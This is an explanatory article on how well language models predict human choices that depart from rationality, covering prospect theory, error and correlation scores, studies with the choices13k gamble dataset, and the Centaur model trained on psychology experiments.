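# How well language models predict irrational human decisions

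## What counts as an irrational decision and how a prediction of it is scored

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Much of the training text concerns what people want and how they behave, and in the early 2020s researchers began to use the models to forecast people's choices. They describe a choice to the model, ask what people would do, and compare the answer with what people did. Marketers now pre-test messages this way, and product teams use simulated customers to decide which features to build.

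Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have collected cases in which people repeatedly break the rules of rational choice in the same direction. A forecaster who assumes that people choose rationally or at random will miss this pattern. How well language models predict these choices depends partly on what counts as irrational and partly on how predictions are scored, and published tests differ on both.

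### Benchmarks of rationality

Whether a choice is irrational depends on the standard used. The simplest standard is expected value, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of $45 has an expected value of $36, so by this standard a rational person prefers it to a sure $30. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the rational choice between gambles this way.

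As a standard for people it is too strict. Someone who takes the sure $30 gives up $6 on average and gets certainty in return, which may be a good trade if the rent is due. Economists therefore prefer expected utility: replace each payoff with its utility, meaning how much that sum is worth to the person, and then weight by probability as before. If each extra dollar is worth a little less than the last, the person will avoid some gambles with a high expected value. Let utility be the square root of the money, for instance. The sure $30 then scores 5.48 and the gamble 0.8 × 6.71 = 5.37, and this person takes the $30 without any confusion about the odds. Risk aversion of this kind is a taste. (For sums as small as $45 a person with savings has little reason to be so cautious, and there expected value is a fair approximation. With a house at stake it is not.)

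Expected utility theory requires a person to apply the same utilities everywhere. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) observe that the modern theory tests rationality only by whether a person's preferences are coherent, which avoids the need to define which values are good. Coherence requires, among other things, that a person make the same choice when the same options are worded differently.

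Games need another benchmark because the best move depends on what the other players do. An equilibrium is a set of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the beauty-contest game among its tests of language models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so it makes no sense to pick a number above 67. If everyone sees that, it makes no sense to pick one above 44 either, and repeating the argument leaves only 0, which is the equilibrium. But if the group averages 30, a player who picks 20 wins, so departing from equilibrium is a mistake only when the others play it.

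Calculating expected value or expected utility requires stated numbers, which everyday choices rarely include. Without numbers, almost any choice can pass as rational. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) compares a payoff of 1 for sure with a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so the gamble is better whatever happens. But when a writer describes the sure payoff as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the gamble as an option for people who enjoy the excitement of a larger gain, taking the sure payoff is quite reasonable.

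### A pair of gambles that no utilities can explain

In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman used a pair of problems to test whether people's choices are coherent. They gave the problems to separate groups of students and told each group that one participant in ten would play for real money. The low-odds problem is the same as the high-odds problem, except that both probabilities are divided by four.

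| Problem | Option with the $30 prize | Option with the $45 prize |
|---|---|---|
| High odds (77 people) | $30 for sure: 78% chose it | 80% chance of $45: 22% chose it |
| Low odds (81 people) | 25% chance of $30: 42% chose it | 20% chance of $45: 58% chose it |

Expected value favours the $45 option in both problems, by $36 to $30 and by $9 to $7.50. The majority chose the other option in the high-odds problem, which by itself shows only caution. That choice is inconsistent with the majority's preference for the $45 option in the low-odds problem.

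Suppose a person maximises expected utility, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0, since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If they prefer the sure $30 to the 80% chance of $45, then u(30) is greater than 0.8 × u(45). Dividing both sides by four shows that 0.25 × u(30) is greater than 0.2 × u(45), so they must also prefer the 25% chance of $30 in the low-odds problem. A person takes the $30 option in both problems if u(30) is more than 80% of u(45), and the $45 option in both if it is less. The square-root chooser, for whom the figure is 82%, takes the $30 option twice. An expected-utility maximiser, however cautious, cannot prefer the sure $30 in one problem and the 20% chance of $45 in the other.

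Different people answered the two problems, so nobody in this experiment reversed a preference. But if everyone maximised expected utility, the $30 option should have been about equally popular in both groups. Instead, 78% of one group and 42% of the other chose it, a gap about five times what chance would typically produce. Tversky and Kahneman also gave all the problems to 205 other people, this time without payment. Of these, 85 chose the sure $30 and then the 20% chance of $45, while 24 made the opposite switch. The remaining 96, a little under half, made choices consistent with maximising expected utility.

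Another group of 85 people saw the low-odds problem reworded as a two-stage game, with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Anyone who reached the second stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall chances were 25% for the $30 and 20% for the $45, exactly as in the low-odds problem, yet 74% chose the $30, compared with 42% under the original wording. This violates consistency across equivalent descriptions, which the two psychologists regard as a more fundamental requirement than the one violated by people's choices in the original pair of problems. They don't call such people irrational in every sense, because looking for all the other ways to describe a problem takes effort, and acting on the first description can be a defensible way to save it.

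### How prospect theory produces the reversal

Prospect theory is a model of risky choice in which people weigh losses above gains and distort probabilities. Its authors offer it as a description of behaviour, in contrast to the classical theory, which Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call a model of "an idealized decision maker". It replaces money with a value, replaces each probability with a decision weight, and multiplies the two. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both functions a definite form:

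- Value of a gain x: v(x) = x^0.88. Value of a loss of the same size: −2.25 × x^0.88.
- Weight of a probability p of a gain: w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

The parameter values are median estimates from 25 graduate students. The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain, but it isn't used here because none of these problems involve losses. The weighting function leaves certainty at 1, lowers a probability of 0.8 to a weight of 0.61, and raises probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2 to weights of 0.29 and 0.26.

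In the high-odds problem, the sure $30 is worth 30^0.88, or 19.9, and the gamble is worth 0.61 × 28.5, or 17.3, so the $30 is the better choice. In the low-odds problem, the 25% chance of $30 is worth 5.8 and the 20% chance of $45 is worth 7.4, so the preference reverses, as it did among the students.

The weighting function alone produces the reversal, which remains when distorted probabilities are combined with plain dollar amounts. It disappears with ordinary probabilities and an exponent of 0.88, because the $45 option then wins both times. Going from certainty to 80% reduces an option's weight by 39%, whereas going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only about 10%, although both steps cut the probability by a fifth. The match is weak evidence for the theory, which was designed to explain violations of this sort.

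### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster predicts the share of people who will take the $45 option in each problem. The true shares are 0.22 and 0.58. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and true shares, and lower is better.

One forecaster believes that people maximise expected value, and so predicts 1 both times. The gaps are 0.78 and 0.42, their squares are 0.61 and 0.18, and the error, the mean of the squares, is 0.39. Another forecaster knows nothing and predicts 0.5 both times, which gives gaps of 0.28 and 0.08 and an error of 0.04. Squaring penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, so the first forecaster's error is about nine times the second's.

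Always predicting 50% also scores better than mechanically applying a correct theory. Someone who uses prospect theory and assumes that everybody takes the option with the higher value will predict 0 for the first problem and 1 for the second. That forecast gets the majority right in both problems, but its error is 0.11, more than double the error from always predicting 50%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many people will choose the other option, as well as know which option the theory rates higher.

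The same thing happens across nearly 10,000 gamble problems from a large public dataset, where Liu and colleagues found that always picking the higher expected value had an error of 0.258 against human choices. Predicting 50% every time can never have an error above 0.25. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use a similar baseline. A model scores 0 if it does only as well as spreading its prediction equally over all the options, and 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly. Of the 45 models they tested, ten scored below 0, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

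Any such score depends on the baseline. Economists use a measure called *completeness*, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) defines as (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error). The lowest achievable error here is about 0.003, because with about 80 people per problem, luck in who took part would leave even a perfect forecaster with that much error. On the pair, mechanical prospect theory therefore has a completeness of 72% if the baseline is the expected-value forecaster, and about −180% if it is the forecaster who says 50%.

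A published completeness figure depends on how the model's parameters were chosen and on which baseline and best achievable score were used. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), prospect theory has a completeness of 97% at predicting the sure sum that people consider equal to a lottery, when its parameters are fitted to the same kind of data and the baseline guesses the midpoint. With parameters from earlier literature, it achieves about two-thirds of that performance, and with parameters drawn at random, it does worse than the midpoint. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) takes expected value as its baseline and the error of a machine-learning system, TabPFN, as its best achievable score, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

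Correlation (r) measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever their size. A forecaster who said that 1% and then 2% of people would take the $45 option would have a correlation of 1 with the truth, even though the error would be 0.18, because the forecast rises when the outcome rises and any two points lie on a line. For the forecaster who always says 50%, correlation is undefined because the forecasts never vary.

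With thousands of problems, a perfect correlation is harder to achieve, but one score can still improve while the other gets worse. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo (2024) to predict individual choices between gambles, with and without a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Reasoning raised the correlation with human choices from 0.58 to 0.63, but it also raised the error from 0.137 to 0.160. For Llama-3-70B (2024), the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and the error from 0.114 to 0.163. The error probably rose because models that reasoned gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a question, so each forecast became 0% or 100%, like that of the mechanical prospect theorist.

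Some papers also report directional accuracy, the share of problems in which the forecast falls on the correct side of 50%. It has the same limitation. In the tests by Marantz and Plonsky, DeBERTa, a small older model, had the highest directional accuracy, 92%, but its error of 0.0162 was well above the 0.0121 of a GPT-4o model with 87% directional accuracy.

### Four things to predict

The predictions so far have been of a group average, here the share of people who choose an option. Pollsters and retailers often need only this average.

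Predicting the spread of people's answers is more demanding. With two options, the share of people choosing each one determines the spread, but when people name a price or pick a number from 0 to 100, a forecast can get the mean right and the spread badly wrong. Huang and colleagues score forecasts by the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. In 2026, they found that answers from leading general-purpose models had only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers.

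A treatment effect is the difference in average response between people shown one version of something and people shown another. In the low-odds problem, 26% of people took the $45 option under the two-stage wording and 58% did under the plain wording, an effect of 32 percentage points. The forecaster who always says 50% predicts no effect, which is no help to anyone choosing between the wordings, despite the excellent mean squared error. Someone who predicted 46% and 78% would be 20 points too high on both averages but exactly right about the effect. Advertisers and campaigners mostly need predictions of treatment effects, and *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) scores models on these effects, using what people did in randomised field experiments.

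The last thing to predict is one person's choice. If the 205 people who answered all the problems had maximised expected utility, each person's answer to the high-odds problem would have revealed their answer to the low-odds one. But 77% of those who had taken the sure $30 went on to take the 20% chance of $45, as did 74% of those who had gambled at high odds, so knowing the earlier choice barely helped to predict the later one. Predicting the $45 option for everybody would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 47% for predicting that each person would stay consistent.

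A figure of 76% reflects no insight into individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues this for survey answers and compares every model with simple statistical predictors that use only people's demographics. None of its four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B) predicted individuals better than the strongest of these predictors. Accuracy also has a ceiling, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out for lotteries. People put different values on the same lottery, so a rule that gives one answer per lottery cannot match them all.

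A model can do well at one target and poorly at another. *BehaviorBench* ranked 20 models. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, came 2nd at matching distributions and 18th at predicting individuals. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, came 11th on distributions and 4th on individuals.

### Three ways of asking

The most direct way to get a prediction is to ask the model what other people will do. The researcher can ask about one participant many times and tally the answers, or ask once for the share of the whole group that will choose each option. If the model predicts the more popular option every time it is asked about one participant, the tally for that option is 100%, even if the model would estimate its share at 60% when asked about the group.

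The researcher can instead have the model answer as a person, either an unnamed participant or a persona described in the prompt. In principle, this measures something different, because a model could predict reckless choices well without making them itself. But Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked their models to predict one participant's choice, predict the proportion, or choose for themselves.

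The remaining way is fine-tuning, which here means further training an existing model on records of human choices. Marantz and Plonsky compared it with role-play on gambles described in words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 900 problems and tested it on 100 others, where its error was 0.0121. Models that answered as participants had an error of 0.0170, even after a statistical correction that also used human choices. Fine-tuning gave better estimates of how many people would choose each option, but both approaches identified the more popular option in 87% of the problems.

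## Predicting choices between gambles

Gambles make a convenient test because every payoff and probability is stated. A researcher can calculate what an expected-value maximiser would choose, then check whether a language model's predictions are closer to those choices or to the ones people made. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and their paper is the main evidence that language models predict more rational choices than people make.

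### The data and the three tasks

The human choices come from choices13k, a public dataset of 13,006 problems that the psychologist Joshua Peterson and colleagues described in 2021. Each problem offers two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the dataset records how often they chose each gamble. One example, given in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), is a choice between $27 for sure and a gamble that pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The gamble has the higher expected value, $31.70, but nine times in ten it pays $2 less than the sure option.

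Liu and colleagues excluded problems that hid the probabilities or gave people no feedback on their choices, which left 9,831 problems. They tested five models from 2024: Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI. The three tasks were to predict which gamble a participant would choose, to predict the percentage of participants who would choose each gamble, and to choose a gamble as a participant. Because of the cost, they ran Claude 3 Opus only on the first task and only with a chain of thought. They ran the other models on all three tasks, with and without a chain of thought.

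The table shows results for predicting a single participant. Its correlations are rank correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the outcomes, so they differ slightly from the ordinary correlations quoted earlier for the same models.

| Model | Correlation with people, without → with reasoning | Squared error against people | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
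| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – → 0.58 | – → 0.171 | – → 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 | 0.28 → 0.94 |

People's own choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the higher expected value. With reasoning, every model's predictions had a higher one, and GPT-4o's reached 0.94. When two sets of answers are all yes or no, the squared error between them is simply the share of problems on which they disagree, and by that measure GPT-4o's predictions departed from the expected-value rule in about 3% of the problems. The equivalent figure for people is 26%. (It apparently refers to the option that most people chose in each problem, since a correlation of 0.48 and an error of 0.258 fit together only on that basis.)

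GPT-4o's choices correlate with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.48 for expected value, but this is not good evidence that GPT-4o captures something about people that expected value misses. The 0.61 uses the full percentages of people choosing each gamble, while the 0.48 seems to use only majorities, which usually lowers a correlation. A model that follows expected value 97% of the time also has little room to predict people much better than expected value does.

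Predictions made without reasoning were less rational, but not much more like human choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers GPT-4-Turbo gave without reasoning. The best fit was a mixture theory, in which most answers are based on the correct probabilities and a minority on the assumption that every outcome is equally likely. When Peterson's group had earlier fitted the same theory to people's choices, the second component was instead an S-shaped curve, which means that people distort probabilities but don't ignore them.

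### How correlation and error can both rise

Reasoning pushed GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts to 0% or 100%, which raised both their correlation with people's choices and their squared error. A made-up example with four problems shows how this happens.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the gamble | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | | |
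| Cautious forecaster | 50% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.030 |
| All-or-nothing forecaster | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.125 |

The all-or-nothing forecaster predicts the majority choice correctly in every problem, so its forecasts correlate highly with the outcomes. But each forecast is 30 or 40 points too extreme, which raises its squared error. The cautious forecaster predicts the wrong majority in problem C and ranks A and B in the wrong order, but its squared error is lower because it is never off by more than 20 points.

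When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning, the researchers tallied 15 to 33 answers per problem, and its forecasts were cautious. When it used reasoning, they recorded a single answer per problem, and its forecasts were all-or-nothing.

Two other results fit this explanation. First, the researchers asked GPT-4o only once per problem in both conditions, so its forecasts were all-or-nothing with or without reasoning, and reasoning lowered its error from 0.199 to 0.164. Second, when GPT-4-Turbo had to give a percentage, which allows a moderate answer, reasoning raised the ordinary correlation from 0.48 to 0.63 and lowered the error from 0.195 to 0.120. So reasoning helped GPT-4-Turbo identify the more popular gamble, but it did not make the forecasts suitably uncertain, and even the percentages had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

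An error of 0.120 is still poor. Always predicting 50% would have had an error of roughly 0.05, lower than any model's in any of the three tasks. This estimate is derived from the published figures. For all-or-nothing forecasts, the error depends mainly on the correlation and on how much people's percentages vary from problem to problem, and the figures imply that those percentages have a standard deviation of about 0.22.

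### Predictions for a monkey

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey and of people described by sex and age, in six groups ranging from women aged 18–35 to men aged 65–85. With reasoning, its predictions for the six groups had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and 0.53 to 0.55 with real people's choices. For the monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with real people's choices rose to 0.63.

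If GPT-4o had merely added random noise to an expected-value calculation, its predictions would have moved away from people's choices as well. Some of the errors it attributed to the monkey must therefore be errors that people make, which suggests that GPT-4o could produce such patterns but did not apply them when the prompt described a person. The monkey predictions matched people better than the human descriptions did only when GPT-4o used reasoning. Without it, their correlation with people's choices was 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 to 0.53 for the human descriptions.

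### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues argue that the models expect people to be more rational than they are, a mistake people also make about each other. Their evidence is an experiment in which the model sees a choice and has to infer what the chooser likes, instead of predicting the choice.

The materials come from a 2017 study by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Participants saw 47 choices that someone had made between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a particular candy, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Another group did the same with electric shocks in place of candy.

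In the standard account, a rational observer assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more, with a probability proportional to e^U, where U is the total value of the items in the option. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of any hypothesis that made the observed choice more likely. If every other candy is worth 1 and X is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, then seeing someone take X when nothing else is on offer leaves the chance that X is worth 2 at 50%. The chance rises to 73% if they take X over one other candy, and to 81% if they give up two candies for it. Jern and colleagues found that rankings calculated this way had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings for candy, and of 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on the exact measure of preference.

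GPT-4-Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each model compare them two at a time, for a total of 1,081 pairs. They then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each one won. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks with reasoning, and 0.65 and 0.51 without it. Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the five models, had correlations of 0.66 and 0.53 with reasoning.

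The paper interprets the results of both experiments as signs of the same belief, that other people choose rationally. People break the rules of rational choice when they choose between gambles, but they assume others are rational when interpreting their choices, and the models make the same assumption. That would also explain why simulated people can seem so lifelike, because human judges compare the simulation with their own mistaken idea of how others behave. If so, asking people whether a simulation looks realistic is a poor way to check it.

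However, "rational" means different things in the two experiments. In the candy experiment, it means only that people tend to pick what they like, with room for error. Someone can believe that and still expect a stranger to turn down a good bet. The shock results are also hard to reconcile with a simple account, since GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to either version of the rational calculation (0.68 and 0.74). The model had evidently picked up some of the ways human observers depart from the rational standard.

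A direct test would ask people to forecast others' choices in the same gambles and compare their forecasts with the models'. Liu and colleagues did not collect such forecasts, which they list as a limitation. They instead cite a 2006 paper by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people's predictions of others' choices under risk were closer to risk neutral (based on expected value) than their own choices. When people were risk-averse, they predicted that others would be too, but less so. The models err in the same direction, but it is unknown whether the two errors are similar in size.

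### Where the assumption might come from

Liu and colleagues suggest that training text is partly responsible. Writers and editors remove mistakes and faulty arguments from books, articles and blog posts before publication, so models trained on this text may learn from tidier reasoning than people use to make choices. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the later stage of training, in which people rate a chatbot's answers, may fit models to human expectations more than to human behaviour, because the ratings may reflect what people expect from the model.

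They did not test either idea, and their results show that edited text cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o had the same training in both conditions, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value when it answered at once and 0.94 when it reasoned first. A more mundane explanation is that written reasoning gives the model space to do the multiplication. It works out that one gamble is worth $31.70 and the other $27, then predicts that people will choose the one with the higher value. On this account, its immediate answers look less rational because it hasn't done the arithmetic, and its assumptions about people may be much the same in both conditions.

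The prompts probably contributed too. In all three tasks, they described the choice as one made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally has good reason to predict the choice with the higher expected value. The researchers varied the person's age and sex to check that the result was robust, but this does not address the problem, which is the stated goal.

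A better prompt is not easy to find, though. In their tests with gambles described in words, Marantz and Plonsky wrote ten personalities based on a successful psychological theory of choice, including the Guardian, which was especially sensitive to whether an outcome was a gain or a loss. They had the model answer as each personality and fitted weights to combine the answers. The error was 0.0220, higher than the 0.0170 for the same model with no personality.

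### Is expected value a fair standard?

Cautious people can reject the option with the higher expected value without being confused. In choices13k, the bonus rule can give people another reason to reject it. According to the prompts, participants received 10% of their payoff as a bonus, or nothing if the payoff was negative. Suppose the choice is between a sure $5 and a coin toss that wins or loses $30. The sure $5 has the higher expected value, since the toss is worth nothing on average. But the sure $5 earns a bonus of 50 cents, while the toss earns an average bonus of $1.50 because participants don't pay for losses. A participant who chose the toss to make more money would count as irrational by the paper's standard. So in problems with possible losses, some of the choices that depart from expected value may be sensible.

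This weakens the claim about rationality more than the claim about prediction, because the models' errors in predicting people's choices were at least 0.09 in every version of the test. Zhu and colleagues report much lower errors of 0.0113 for the best theory-based neural network trained on choices13k and 0.0204 for a version of prospect theory with a neural network added. Those systems had learned from thousands of human choices and the language models had not, so the comparison mainly indicates how predictable the choices are.

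### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

All five models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, before developers began to train models extensively to reason at length before answering. The closest study to a repeat is SimBench, in which Hu and colleagues included 500 problems from choices13k among 20 datasets and asked models released up to spring 2025 to estimate the percentage of people who chose each option. The models did worse on the gambles than on ordinary opinion questions. Part of the reason may be that SimBench scores models against an even split between the options, which is hard to beat on these gambles because people are often fairly evenly divided over them.

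Averaged over all 20 datasets, extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 out of 100 when it reasoned before answering, GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads models to predict overly rational choices, when people actually rely on rules of thumb. This would fit Liu and colleagues' findings, but an average over 20 datasets, many of them opinion surveys, is weak evidence for it.

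Two papers from early 2026 have clearer results, but they are about which gambles the models themselves choose, not how well they predict people's choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value. The correlations were below 0.5 for models built mainly for conversation, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither kind chose much like people. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models matched people less closely.

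People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value here, against 0.48 in choices13k. Ge and colleagues used just three basic pairs of gambles, in several versions, and picked pairs that bring out human departures from expected value, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about gambles in general. The division between conversational and reasoning models is more informative, because it also appeared between two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The standard version chose like a conversational model, and the version trained for mathematics chose like a reasoning model. This supports the idea that calculation causes much of the effect.

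When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, such as 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0, every leading model's choices followed expected value less closely and became more like people's. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, followed expected value more closely when they saw the list.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that several families of models came closer to maximising expected value with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value was higher. It treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of giving losses more weight than gains. Reasoning models also maximised expected gains when the instructions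 set no goal, so the wording of Liu and colleagues' prompts is unlikely to be the only cause of this behaviour. But Qwen3-4B was not rational in every way. When it chose between a known 50% chance and an unknown one, it almost always avoided the unknown one, a tendency that people show less strongly.

At least one result doesn't fit this pattern. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's choices in lottery games with choices simulated by GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024. Both models were more risk-averse than the human participants, whereas an expected-value maximiser would have been indifferent to risk. o1-mini was closer to the participants than GPT-4o was. Both models did worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was nearer to the participants' everyday language.

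The reasoning models of 2025 still tend to favour expected value when they choose for themselves. There is less evidence about how models predict other people's choices. In 2024 it made little difference whether a model chose for itself or predicted a participant, but a newer model could well maximise expected value for itself and still predict that most people will take the sure $30. None of these experiments tested this with the strongest models of late 2026.

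Reasoning doesn't have to lead a model to predict that people will maximize expected value. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to reason before predicting the percentage of people who chose each gamble in choices13k, and rewarded it for predictions close to the actual percentages. Its error was 0.0148, about the same as when they trained it to answer directly. In its written reasoning, the model still calculated expected values, but it discussed people's dislike of risk about as much.

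## Models trained on records of human choices

The Qwen model that learned to predict choices in choices13k was trained on only one kind of decision. Centaur, the best-known model of this type, was trained on 160 psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict behaviour in any experiment researchers can describe in words. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological theories in almost every comparison, but critics dispute what that success means.

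### From an experiment to training text

Binz and colleagues collected experiments with a public record of every choice and rewrote them by hand as text. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. It covers gambles, memory tests and many *bandits*, games where a person repeatedly picks from the same options and learns from the payoffs which is best.

Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, the instructions explain that the participant will plant trees in two gardens and must learn which type grows best in each, and then the trees appear one by one. In one trial, a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 appears for the North garden. The participant presses J to reject it, gets 0 points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50. Double angle brackets surround the J and every other key the participant pressed, so that a program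 can find the choices.

A language model processes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training normally scores its predictions for every token in the text. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur only on the tokens that recorded human choices, so predicting the wording of the instructions did not improve its score. To predict the J, it could use the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The penalty for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the key the person pressed. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

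The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers used a method that needs less, called low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the model multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. The method leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, so the output becomes XW + αXL₁L₂, where α sets the strength of the addition. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers, while the two thin tables, 8 numbers wide in Centaur's case, hold about 131,000 in total. Across the whole model, the number of added parameters was 0.15% of the original number. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training made the model overfit, meaning that it matched its training data more closely but predicted new data less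 well.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the other 10% and on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The scores in the table are average penalties, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Psychological theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
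| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 for people not in its training data means that it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made. The theories, which included prospect theory and several models of learning from reward, gave about 57%, and Llama gave about 56%. Centaur predicted choices better than the theories in all but one experiment.

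Part of this margin may come from the researchers' decision to fit one set of parameters for all participants. As a result, prospect theory made the same prediction for a cautious person and a reckless one facing the same gamble, while Centaur had each person's earlier choices in its prompt and could adjust to them. Theories whose parameters were updated after each person's choices would have been a stronger baseline.

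The new cover story replaced the original task's spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur kept most of its advantage, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the spaceship text. The large gap in the three-option bandit is less impressive because guessing evenly among three options gives a penalty of 1.10, and the theory, with parameters from a two-option game, did little better. For logical reasoning, the researchers had no suitable theory for comparison. The penalty of 1.65 on that task is not comparable with the others because it depends on the number of possible answers.

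Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some games alone, with its own choices fed back into the prompt. This is harder than predicting a real person's next move, because early mistakes can accumulate. In a two-option bandit, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, some plan ahead, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players included all three types, so it reproduced some of the variety among people as well as their average behaviour.

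### What happens when the instructions change

A good score does not show what information the model used. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the theories did. But Centaur might have inferred the task from the rest of the transcript, so Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to output J at every choice, or deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

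Centaur still beat the theories on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the key presses. If it had followed the misleading instruction, it would have predicted J every time and matched people's choices badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

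The misleading order is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict the participant, and the transcript showed a participant who didn't always press J. A human reader asked to guess the next key would also have concluded that this participant was ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions leaves plenty of clues too, including the line about the 50 points that a tree would have earned. The test with only key presses is better evidence of a shortcut. Its results also indicate that the theories miss regularities in the sequence of people's choices.

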